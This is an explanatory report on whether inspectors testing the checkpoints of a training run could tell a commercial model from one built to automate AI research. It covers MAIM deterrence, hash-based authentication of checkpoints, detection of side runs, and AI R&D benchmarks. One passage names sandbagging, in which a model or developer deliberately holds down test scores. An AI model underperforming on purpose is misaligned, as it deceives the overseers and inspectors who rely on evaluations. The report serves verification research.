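# Inferring a Training Run's Purpose from Capability Evaluations of Its Checkpoints

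## What inspectors would be asked to tell apart

Checkpoint inspection is a proposed way to verify agreements between states on AI development. A state would let inspectors from a rival or an international body test saved copies of an AI model while the developer is still training it. Suppose a government declares that a large training run will produce a commercial model, but a rival government fears that it will produce a system that does AI research by itself, giving the first country a lead that the rival cannot close. The inspectors would have to judge from the test scores whether the declaration is credible. No treaty in force gives anyone the right to test these copies, though one draft treaty would require states to hand them over on request.

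### Training runs, checkpoints and tests

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. For the most capable models, it takes thousands of specialised chips and can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

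The run starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents and code. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge and skill, but it may answer a question with another question, as if continuing a list of questions. In post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to successful results. After that, the model follows instructions, reasons through problems and can work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools.

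Developers save the weights at intervals during a training run, partly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that someone with the right software can run, test or train further. In a hypothetical case, a government declares a four-month run at one large datacentre and states that the developer will sell the result as an assistant for office work and programming. Its rival's inspectors are allowed to test three checkpoints.

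| Checkpoint | When the developer saves it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Early | End of month one | A model a third of the way through pre-training |
| Middle | End of month three | The base model, with pre-training complete |
| Final | End of month four | The finished model, after a month of post-training |

Inspectors would use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. They might give the checkpoint some hours to repair a training program with a hidden fault, then check whether the program runs. Repeating this over many tasks gives a success rate. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart examine the idea of states evaluating each other's models. They say the main difficulties are making sure that the inspectors have the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having evaluations that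 work. Solving all of these would give inspectors a reliable measurement of the model's ability, but their governments want to know the training run's purpose.

### Where the demand comes from

The demand goes back to "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and that it would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, by means ranging from covert interference with a training run to physical attack on a datacentre. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

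The threat of sabotage is stabilising only if states aim it at the right projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore wanted states to tell destabilising AI projects from acceptable use, so that nobody disables a datacentre that merely runs consumer services. They expected the threat to give states the leverage to demand inspections, and they envisaged AI verifiers that would examine a site and return a simple verdict, which protects trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that a compliance test could output only yes or no to leak as little as possible, and that each further detail would make the result clearer but risk exposing something sensitive.

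The project they feared most was an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the scheme, defines this as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. They estimate that once systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's present computing stock could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If research effort kept yielding the returns that past data suggest, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Both conditions are open to doubt, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence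 is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the process. Governments could worry about this without settling the question, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI self-improvement as a red line that many decision makers already recognise.

People run a recursion with a model after they have built it. Hendrycks's example of the red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, which no test of a checkpoint can observe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours halting frontier AI development, objected that a response at that stage would come as late as possible. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also discusses whether states could draw the line earlier, at the development of capabilities that would make a recursion possible. Checkpoint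 inspection applies to this earlier line. It gives a rival more time, but inspectors must judge a use of the model that has not begun and may never begin.

Jason Ross Arnold doubted that rivals could see enough of each other's progress at all. His essay, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons:

- Chips, computing power and datacentres are poor proxies for progress, because better algorithms can substitute for them. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 surprised American officials by how little it had cost.
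- Progress may come in bursts too fast for the monitoring to follow.
- The work goes on in many laboratories and at many sites.
- Observation involves espionage, which can provoke the rival and also lets the observer steal what it sees.

Testing checkpoints addresses the first of these better than counting chips does, because a clever algorithm affects what the model can do whether or not the inspectors know that the algorithm exists. Testing helps with the second only to the extent that inspections are frequent, and with the third only if the developer has declared the run. It has mixed effects on the fourth, since an agreed inspection replaces some spying but also brings a rival's experts close to the developer's most valuable file.

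Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. They reply that any race for superintelligence has this problem, and that their scheme would reduce it through transparency and verification. That is reasonable, but it makes the scheme depend heavily on inspection. MIRI also finds the proposed route to inspection circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack over a red line that it cannot monitor until the threat has worked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with each state's own espionage and develop into verification later. If so, the first inspectors would arrive amid threats, at sites that both governments already regard as targets.

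### Capability, specialisation and intent

Arms inspectors have often had a simpler question to answer. After the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked that no truck left with a banned missile. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use this example in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* to show that the question changes with AI, from whether a substance is present to whether a capability is dangerous. In the invented case, inspectors would instead be asked what the capability is for.

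Suppose the inspectors report that the final checkpoint "is a research-automation model". They could mean that the model can do AI research (capability), that the developer specially trained it to do AI research (specialisation), or that the owner intends to use it for AI research (intent). Evidence for one of these claims is not enough on its own to establish another.

The tests measure capability, but even here the inspectors must assume that the score reflects the model's full ability. A high score on sound, unseen tasks is good evidence that the model has the ability. A low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the inspectors may have handled the model badly, or the developer or the model itself may have held the score down, which is called sandbagging. MIRI also points out that developers can extend a model's abilities considerably after a competent evaluation, through post-training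 and through the software that lets it act as an agent. A poor result from the middle checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of what the same weights could do a month later.

To infer specialisation from capability, the inspectors have to assume that the model would not have gained the skill anyway. MIRI's essay is strongest in challenging this assumption. Frontier models improve at many skills together, and a model that leads at programming will probably also bring new abilities relevant to AI development, whether or not anyone aimed at them. The assistant in the invented case has to read unfamiliar code, run it and find out why it fails, which is also how AI research engineers spend much of their time. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that by August 2026 these systems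 were doing 26% of its research and development work under only broad supervision by people, up from 1% in March. Even if these self-reported figures are considerably overstated, they show a seller of commercial models using AI for a substantial part of its research, so inspectors would expect an honestly declared commercial model to score highly on research tasks.

To establish specialisation, inspectors therefore need something to compare the score with, or a look at how the developer trained the model. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem, a rule against frontier models specialised for military purposes, and suggest that states might write such a rule as a limit on training data, such as weapons data. AI research has no similarly distinctive training data, because the code, papers and experiments that teach a model to do it would also go into training an ordinary programming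 assistant.

The last step, inferring intent from specialisation, depends on owners using a model for whatever they specialised it in, and this can fail in either direction. A developer might train a model heavily on AI research and then sell it to the many companies that build models and would pay for help. Another might use ten thousand copies of a general model to develop its successor. Companies use such systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues observe, and substantial automation could happen without outsiders noticing.

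The distinction is harder to draw if the owner wants both a commercial model and one that automates research. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If they are right, the developer in the invented case could sincerely declare its run commercial and still expect the same model to take over much of its research. The two kinds of run differ in their main aim, which can change after the inspectors leave or after a government requisitions the model.

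Baker and colleagues limit their survey of verification methods to rules that states can express as measurable properties of models, data and code. An owner's plans are not a property of the weights, so inspectors have to learn about them from people. The survey lists the researchers who do the work and the executives and officials who order it. Inspectors can sometimes learn what these people know through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Test scores cannot replace their testimony, but may help inspectors decide what to ask them.

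### The two errors

Inspectors can mistake a research-automation run for a commercial one, or a commercial run for something else. In most inspection regimes, either mistake leads to a dispute. Under MAIM, the first may keep a state from attacking when it otherwise would, and the second may lead it to attack a commercial run.

Arnold's essay has an example of each. In the first, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States activates its sabotage plans, which may lead to retaliation. In the second, American agencies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. Inspection adds a further risk in both cases. A state whose honest commercial run was attacked is unlikely to let inspectors see its next one. A research-automation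 run that passes inspection is in some ways worse than one that nobody inspected, because the rival now has a reason to relax.

How sure a government must be before it attacks a training run depends on the harm each possible mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the run is for research automation, F the harm from attacking a commercial run, and M the harm from letting a research-automation run proceed. If an attack would avert all of M, attacking does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p exceeds F / (F + M). A government that believes M is nine times F would attack at any probability above 10%. However, MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project and doubts that it could stop one. If an attack averts only a third of M, the threshold rises to F / (F + M/3), which is 25% for the same government.

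The numbers are invented, and no cabinet decides by formula, but the relationship matters for designing inspections. The more catastrophic a government believes a missed run would be, the less suspicion it needs before it acts. If it believes its survival is at stake, the threshold falls close to zero, and even a clean inspection may not lower p enough to reassure it. Arnold describes how each side then expects the other to strike on suspicion, and so has a reason to strike first.

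A mistaken accusation does less harm when the response is milder than sabotage, so a government can act on less certain findings. For ambiguous results, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then seek more intrusive access than the rules normally allow. In extreme cases it may demand that some or all of the computing clusters shut down during the inquiry, which protects against a missed run but could be very expensive for an honest developer. Hendrycks and Khoja also want an escalation ladder, with attacks among its higher steps, and they hold that red lines can deter even if they are ambiguous. That may be true for generals, but inspectors examining a checkpoint need to know which finding would lead their government to escalate, and whether that finding concerns what the model can do, how the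 developer trained it, or what its owner intends.

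## Choosing which checkpoints to test and confirming that they are genuine

In the invented case, the inspectors may test three checkpoints of a four-month run. Their choice matters because models gain ability unevenly, and a stage of a few days can raise a score more than the month before it. The developer supplies the checkpoint files, so the inspectors also need a way to confirm that the files come from the declared run.

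### What a test shows at each stage

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has released checkpoints from every stage of its Olmo 3 models, together with the data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger, 32-billion-weight version took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pre-training took most of that time. Mid-training followed, a short period on selected data rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, then an extension that taught the model to handle longer documents, and finally post-training.

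| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Time taken | Maths score at the end | Coding score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | About 44 days | 48.4 | 29.8 |
| Mid-training | About 1.5 days | 69.7 | 39.7 |
| Long-document extension | About 1 day | 61.4 | 39.7 |
| Post-training | About 9 days | Different tests | Different tests |

Mid-training took less than 3% of the larger model's training time and raised its maths score by 21 points. In the smaller version, with 7 billion weights, the same stage raised the score from 23.5 to 59.8. The larger model's maths score then fell by eight points during the extension, so scores can drop between two checkpoints in honest training.

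A checkpoint from partway through pre-training is mainly useful as an early warning. Inspectors can compare it with older models at a similar point and judge whether the run is heading for something unusually capable. But the checkpoint may fail every hard task. Ettinger and colleagues had this problem with small experimental models, which score no better than chance on many maths and coding tests. They instead measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, which rises before the model can produce that answer itself. Inspectors could use the same method to forecast capabilities, but they would learn very little about the model's intended use, because the developer has not yet reached the stages in which it chooses what to strengthen.

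A checkpoint from after mid-training reveals more about those choices. The Olmo team put instructions and reasoning traces into its mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. If inspectors have tested the model before and after mid-training, they can see which skills improved most, but not what reinforcement learning will add.

Later training can improve a model's capabilities a great deal, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports for a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, V3, rewarding only correct final answers and a required format. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it reached 86.7% with a majority vote over repeated attempts. The training took about 198 hours on 512 chips, at an estimated rental cost of $202,000. Ettinger and colleagues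 cite a figure of $5.576 million for training V3, so this stage cost less than 4% as much as training the base model. Inspectors who tested only the base model would have missed the improvement, whether the training created the ability or brought out one that V3 already had.

Part of the gain came late, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers at step 8,200 of 10,400 and the score jumped. A test at step 8,000 would have missed that jump too. The difficulty of the test also mattered. On another set of maths problems, R1-Zero soon scored 90% to 95% on the easier levels and stayed there, while its score on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%. Inspectors who used only the easier problems would have concluded that the model had stopped improving.

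After the main reinforcement learning, developers usually tune the model for ordinary users. DeepSeek trained its released R1 model for a further 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, and brought in general instructions and human preferences for the last 400. The finished checkpoint gives the best evidence of what the model is good for, because it is the closest to what a customer or a research team would use, but it arrives too late to prevent much. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes monitoring large training runs through their chips, warns that once such a run has produced a model, its owner can copy the weights undetected.

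If the inspectors spaced three tests evenly over the hypothetical run, only one would fall in the month of post-training. They would probably learn more by testing the base model, a checkpoint partway through reinforcement learning, and the finished model, but they would lose a month or two of warning.

### When to test

A treaty could schedule tests by the calendar, which is easy to write down and police, but the developer would also know the dates and could plan its training around them. If tests were thirty days apart, it could fit three training stages as long as R1-Zero's between one test and the next. It could also add chips to do more training in the same thirty days, or delay its final training until the inspectors have finished.

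Testing after each fixed amount of computation removes the advantage of adding chips. But the same amount of computation improves ability by very different amounts at different stages. If inspectors tested the model each time the run had used another tenth of its planned computation, the developer could complete an entire reinforcement learning stage like R1-Zero's between two tests. The interval would have to be much shorter after pre-training. Inspectors would also need to measure the computation, and Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A developer's chips might perform 50% more computation than it honestly declares.

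Testing at each change of stage gives the cleanest comparison, since inspectors can attribute the difference between two scores to what the developer did in between. But the developer decides what counts as a stage. It could move reasoning data into pre-training, or declare one long post-training stage that contains several kinds of training. A stage can also produce several versions of a model. For one step of post-training, the Olmo team trained four versions in parallel with different settings and then chose among them. Inspectors who see only the chosen version do not know what the others could do. Training may also continue after the stage that was presented as the last. After releasing its model, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published an improved version.

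If inspectors can demand a checkpoint at random, the developer cannot plan around a date, but inspectors can still miss short stages. If demands arrive at random, f times a day on average, the probability that none falls within a period of d days is e^(−fd). For R1-Zero's 198 hours, or 8.25 days, that probability is 76% if demands average one a month and 31% if they average one a week. Even with weekly demands, inspectors would miss a stage as short as Olmo's mid-training four times out of five.

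Checkpoints need not be tested when they are saved, however, which makes random selection much more useful. The developer can save a checkpoint every few hours and commit to its contents, as described below. Inspectors later pick a few at random and test them. The developer has to assume that any checkpoint may be tested, although inspectors may learn of a jump in ability only days after it happened. Storage is a constraint, since Shavit estimates that a single checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking that researchers really performed the training they report, draws its random sample at the end of each pass through the data, and the researcher then keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest.

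A reasonable schedule would test a checkpoint at each declared change of stage and randomly chosen checkpoints saved in between. Testing takes time. The Olmo team spent about twelve hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints after a 36-hour stage, and tests in which a model works as an agent can take longer. Pausing the run during testing would leave an honest developer paying for idle chips. But if the run continues, the inspectors report on a model that the developer has already improved, so any capability threshold has to allow for progress made during testing.

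### Tying a checkpoint to the declared run

A developer that wants to hide something could hand over a different model, such as an older checkpoint, a smaller model, or one from a separate, harmless run. Shavit's scheme is the most complete published answer to this problem. With some refinements from later work, it would work as follows.

1. Before the run, the developer records its settings, its starting weights and, where it can, the order of the training data. It gives the inspectors a hash of the record. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The starting weights come from a known random-number generator, so that the developer can't pass off a half-trained model as a fresh start.
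2. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints and gives the inspectors the hash of each one. A file that it alters or swaps later will not match.
3. At random moments, the firmware on each chip, which is its built-in control software, briefly halts the work. It makes a hash of the part of the model in that chip's memory and stores it where the developer cannot change it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could load decoy weights just before each one.
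4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the stored hashes. The developer has to match every hash to a point in its training record.
5. The inspectors select pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. On a trusted cluster, an isolated set of chips in which both sides have confidence, they load the earlier checkpoint, repeat the recorded training steps and compare the result with the later one. The two need only be close, since small hardware differences make repeated runs drift apart.
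6. On the same cluster, the inspectors test the checkpoint whose history they have checked. The developer's weights and data never leave it.

All of these steps are necessary because a matching hash shows only that the developer has not changed the file since committing to it, and the developer could have committed to a decoy from the beginning. The chip logs connect the file to the hardware, and the repeated training connects it to the declared data.

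Recomputing a sample of segments takes far less computation than repeating the run. If a developer has falsified a share x of the segments and inspectors repeat k segments chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is (1 − x)^k. With 1% of segments false, 300 repeats bring that chance down to about 5%. If the run has 10,000 segments, this takes 3% of the original computation. The developer must not know in advance which segments the inspectors will choose, so *SciCheck* selects them using a random number generated after the commitment. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme for checking training that a client has paid a provider to do, requires each segment to start where the previous one ended, so the provider cannot insert extra training between them.

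The arithmetic assumes that a false segment fails when inspectors repeat it. Shavit acknowledges that this is unproven. Researchers have found ways to forge records that pass the original version of the test, which its designers intended for disputes over who owns a model. A government might be willing to spend more on the forgery than the run cost. Inspectors have one advantage because the developer must commit to its record without knowing all the checks they will apply. Shavit compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods.

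According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors need to know whether the declared training produces the declared result and whether some other training could have produced it too. Inspectors can answer only the first question by repeating segments. For the second, Baker and colleagues suggest constraints that any honest record should meet, such as that the scores of successive checkpoints follow the known smooth curves relating performance to computation. That check should work within pre-training but would work poorly across a change of stage, judging by Olmo's 21-point rise in a day and a half.

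Reinforcement learning is harder to verify than pre-training. A developer can commit to the order of its pre-training documents before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training material during the run. Shavit sees no obvious way to commit to that material in advance. The developer could commit to each batch after the model writes it, but this gives weaker assurance. The difficulty matters because R1-Zero's gains came entirely from reinforcement learning.

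Merging checkpoints, an ordinary engineering practice, causes a smaller problem. The Olmo team produced the final 32-billion-weight base model by averaging its last three checkpoints, and had earlier merged two parallel mid-training runs. Training steps alone don't produce an averaged model, so an inspector who tried to reproduce one by repeating a segment of training would fail and might suspect fraud. The developer should record each merge as a separate step, which inspectors can check in minutes.

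### Certifying the test

Inspectors also need to know that the model they are testing is the one they verified, and later that the developer deploys the same model. Scher and Thiergart propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip that runs only code both sides approved and hides each side's secrets from the other. The chip makes a hash of the weights and code and signs it with a private key. An inspector can then compare the signed hash with one from the verified training run, or with one from the chips that serve customers.

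Requiring an exact match is too strict for many honest developers, who often modify a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure audit trail, similar to the version history that programmers keep, which could show that the released model descends from the tested one with only a limited number of changes. How much change to permit is hard to decide, because R1-Zero improved substantially on its base model for only 4% of that model's cost.

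The hardware was not ready when they wrote in late 2024. The sealed environment on Nvidia's H100 chips worked on only one chip at a time, and the largest models need many. Nvidia also had not designed it to resist sophisticated physical attacks. They expected a usable version in one to four years, or longer if existing chips had unfixable flaws.

Inspectors have cruder options in the meantime. They could sit beside the developer's staff during the tests, with access to the code, but this exposes the developer's secrets and they might still be unsure which model was running. In the invented case, they could also wait until the assistant goes on sale, buy access, and repeat the tests. If the public model did much better than the checkpoint they tested, they would know the developer had either substituted a model or trained the checkpoint further. This wouldn't help with a model the developer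 keeps for its own research.

### What engineers have built so far

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the closest thing to a working system, though it was designed to make academic results more trustworthy, not to verify treaties. The software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, links the records so that nobody can alter one unnoticed, and repeats 1% of the updates as a check. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights by secretly replacing, adding or removing training text. The software detected the change almost every time, provided it was large enough to affect the model meaningfully. Earlier statistical methods were poor at detecting added text.

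In the main trials, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. This is a good result for a research prototype, but Shavit thought developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, more than three hundred times as many as the largest model in these trials.

The trust assumptions are a bigger obstacle for arms control. Liu and Sharma's software relies on a small disguised program that runs on the developer's machines, and they assume that the developer can neither forge its behaviour nor extract its code. A university group might reasonably accept that assumption, but a state's intelligence service would make the program its first target. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that it did the training without revealing anything else, don't require this assumption. Liu and Sharma consider them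 usually too slow, though they cite a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang whose title claims that such verification is possible for frontier training.

The rest has mostly only been proposed. Shavit presented the chip logging and the trusted cluster as a design with a list of unsolved problems. Scher and Thiergart judge that the great majority of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone could use them, and they list trusted data centres among those on which work must start early. If governments wanted inspections soon, they would have to rely on people with extensive access to the sites.

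### What a genuine checkpoint leaves unproved

Even if the inspectors are certain that the checkpoint comes from the declared run, they still don't know whether the developer has a better model. The developer could have copied the base model at the end of month three and trained the copy on other chips, while the declared run went on to produce a harmless model.

Shavit's random checks of chips are meant to catch such side runs, because a chip that took part would hold a hash that matches no declared record. More checks are needed when the side run uses a smaller share of the owner's chips. If the run uses n of an owner's C chips for a month, the chance that a single check catches it is slightly below n/C, because a chip used in the run may not have logged anything that month. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that about 60 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching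 a training run of roughly 10^26 operations, the amount then projected for a model with a trillion weights. The same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require about 24,300 checks a year.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 4,200 chip-days, close to the GPT-3 case. By the same formula, catching a run of that size would take about 21,000 checks a year, equal to about a fifth of the owner's chips. Larger side runs would be easier to find, and a developer that wanted a leading research system might well need a larger run.

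Scher and Thiergart describe a complementary method called compute accounting, in which a datacentre's operator shows that its declared work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation. The margin of error is again a problem. Over the four months of the invented run, 100,000 chips provide 288 million chip-hours. If the accounts are accurate to 1%, nearly 2.9 million chip-hours remain unexplained, far more than the 101,000 that R1-Zero's stage needed. Neither method covers chips that the inspectors don't know about. Shavit noted in 2023 that owners already held hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that some chips would need exemptions for other scientific work.

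A side run can also improve the declared model by producing training data for it. When DeepSeek made R1, it used a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning to write about 600,000 worked solutions, then went back to the V3 base model and trained it on them, along with about 200,000 other examples. It used the same collection to train smaller models from other companies. A developer could do this with an undeclared model. Every hash would match, and inspectors who reran any segment would get the recorded result, because the declared run did train on that data. The training record would contain the solutions but might not identify the model that wrote them, so the inspectors would have to find that out from the developer's staff.

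## Testing a checkpoint's ability to do AI research

Once inspectors have a genuine checkpoint on a cluster that both sides trust, they need tasks that resemble the work of AI researchers. Developers and independent testers have built many such tasks, mostly for the parts of research that a program can mark. Few tasks test the parts that require judgement, although a model's ability in those parts may determine whether it could run a research programme with little human help.

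### What existing tests cover

Researchers at an AI company might begin a project by asking whether a cheaper mix of training data would work as well as the current one. They design an experiment, write and debug the code, and speed up the training until it fits their budget. After running the experiment, they decide whether to believe the result and whether the idea deserves more work.

| Part of the work | Existing tests |
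|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Very few, because experts have to judge whether a question was worth asking |
| Designing experiments | Some, mostly with a goal and a score fixed in advance |
| Writing and debugging code | Many, including real faults from research projects |
| Speeding up training | Several, on small models |
| Judging results | Few, with experts or other AI models as judges |

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the coverage is uneven because of how testers mark the work. Most of the tests it surveys give the model a fixed measure to improve, such as the speed of a program, and use software to score the result. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but they leave out research in which the hard part is deciding what to measure or when to give up.

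A few developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. One of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored high enough to be accepted at a workshop in 2025. But conference review is a poor measure of research ability. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

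Nearly all of these tests need a model that can work as an agent for hours, so they suit checkpoints from post-training onwards.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September when the company began releasing the model, describes the most detailed recent suite, which has five tests of "AI self-improvement". OpenAI adopted them because one older test had become too easy and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

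The most realistic of the five uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The set also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment with no hint of what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, so each bug counts for about 2.4 points. That was a meaningful improvement on OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the company's indicative threshold for the level of self-improvement ability it calls High. OpenAI treats debugging as an early indicator of research ability because it requires searching through a lot of material but no new infrastructure.

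In a second test, KernelGen 1P, the model writes kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip. Each kernel has to give correct answers and run faster than a baseline on OpenAI's own hardware. Shortcuts such as moving the calculation to another processor or faking the benchmark result don't count. OpenAI reports that Astra did well. Foreign inspectors would have trouble repeating this test because OpenAI is unlikely to give them its hardware and manuals. If they used a widely sold chip instead, the test might be easier, because the model could have learned a lot about that chip in training and would no longer be working with unfamiliar hardware.

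The NanoGPT test is about pre-training. The model gets one Nvidia H100 chip and a script that trains a small language model. It must change the script so that training reaches a set level of quality as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the original time that it saves:

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

If the original script takes 50 minutes and the model's version takes 20, the score is (50 − 20) / 50, or 60%. Negative scores count as zero, and 100% is unattainable because training would have to take no time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which with the same 50-minute baseline means finishing in about 13.8 minutes, 3.6 times as fast as the original.

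This scale compresses differences at the top. Each doubling of speed halves the gap to 100%, so a version ten times as fast as the baseline scores 90% and one twenty times as fast scores 95%. Inspectors who looked only at the percentages could miss a large advance, so they should also ask for the training times. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but OpenAI cautions that success on a small training setup does not show that a model can design and operate a run at the frontier.

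PostTrainBench Lite covers the next stage of training. The model receives a small base model, one H100, internet access and five hours, and has to raise the base model's score on a particular benchmark. It chooses the training data and the method, and uses intermediate results to decide what to try next. There are twelve combinations, from three base models and four benchmarks: contest mathematics, school mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. The score measures how much of the gap the model closes between the base model and a finished version of it that its developer has trained to follow instructions:

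score = (new result − base result) / (finished version's result − base result)

If the base model answers 20% of the questions correctly, the developer's finished version 60% and the tested model's version 50%, the tested model scores 30/40, or 75%. Any result of 60% or more would score 100%. The test therefore shows whether a model can match a developer's published work on a small model, but not by how much it exceeds that work. A second AI model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives zero to any attempt it catches.

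The test allows five chip-hours, which is tiny compared with real post-training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours, roughly twenty thousand times as many. A model might write good recipes for small experiments and still mishandle a large one, where faults are more expensive and harder to trace.

MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems in the style of Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. One problem is to predict how cells behave. The model builds and trains a system for each problem, and can submit up to three attempts and see their scores. OpenAI then ranks the model's solution against a set of strong reference solutions. It generated these with a harness (software that gives a model tools and repeated attempts) that uses extra computation. A score at the 70th percentile means that the solution beat 70% of the reference solutions; it doesn't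 measure performance against human competitors. If OpenAI rebuilt the reference set with a better model, the same solution would rank lower.

OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra does not reach High in self-improvement. It warns that all its capability results are lower bounds, because different prompts, longer attempts or further training might produce better results. For inspectors, the suite is a good template for testing the middle of the research process. It covers debugging, kernels, pre-training and post-training with tasks that resemble a researcher's daily work. However, the model never chooses the research question, and except in debugging, it can track its progress with a number.

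### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run the same test on each release, so progress is easier to see than in a suite that changes. In the test, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached about three times the original speed on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times the original speed.

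Anthropic says that the multiple of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that nobody should take it as a speed-up of real training. A badly written starting script would give everyone a larger number. Comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative, because they all started from the same code. But the human figure covers only a working day, and a longer attempt might have found more improvements.

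The choice of scale also affects how large a model's lead appears. OpenAI's NanoGPT formula would score a speed-up of three times at 67%, four times at 75%, and 52 times at 98%. A treaty annex that recorded only these percentages would show a model 23 points ahead of a skilled human when its code ran thirteen times as fast as the human's. The two companies' tasks start from different code, so inspectors could not use this conversion to compare Claude with Astra.

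For the invented commercial run, a result like Mythos Preview's would be strong evidence that the checkpoint can optimise a defined experiment. It would not show whether the model could come up with the experiment. Anthropic distinguishes these two abilities and reports that large gaps persist when Claude has to use judgement to choose goals.

### METR's time horizon

Scores on separate tests are hard to combine into a judgement of how much work a model could take over. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a common scale based on human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, which the model may finish in a fraction of that time.

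METR obtains the number in these steps:

1. It pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take four hours and nine hours, the task counts as six hours long. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates instead.
2. It connects the model to a harness and adjusts the setup on a small group of practice tasks.
3. It runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred other tasks, about a thousand runs in total, and reviews suspicious successes.
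4. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time for the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They include RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems for comparing agents with human experts. All the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

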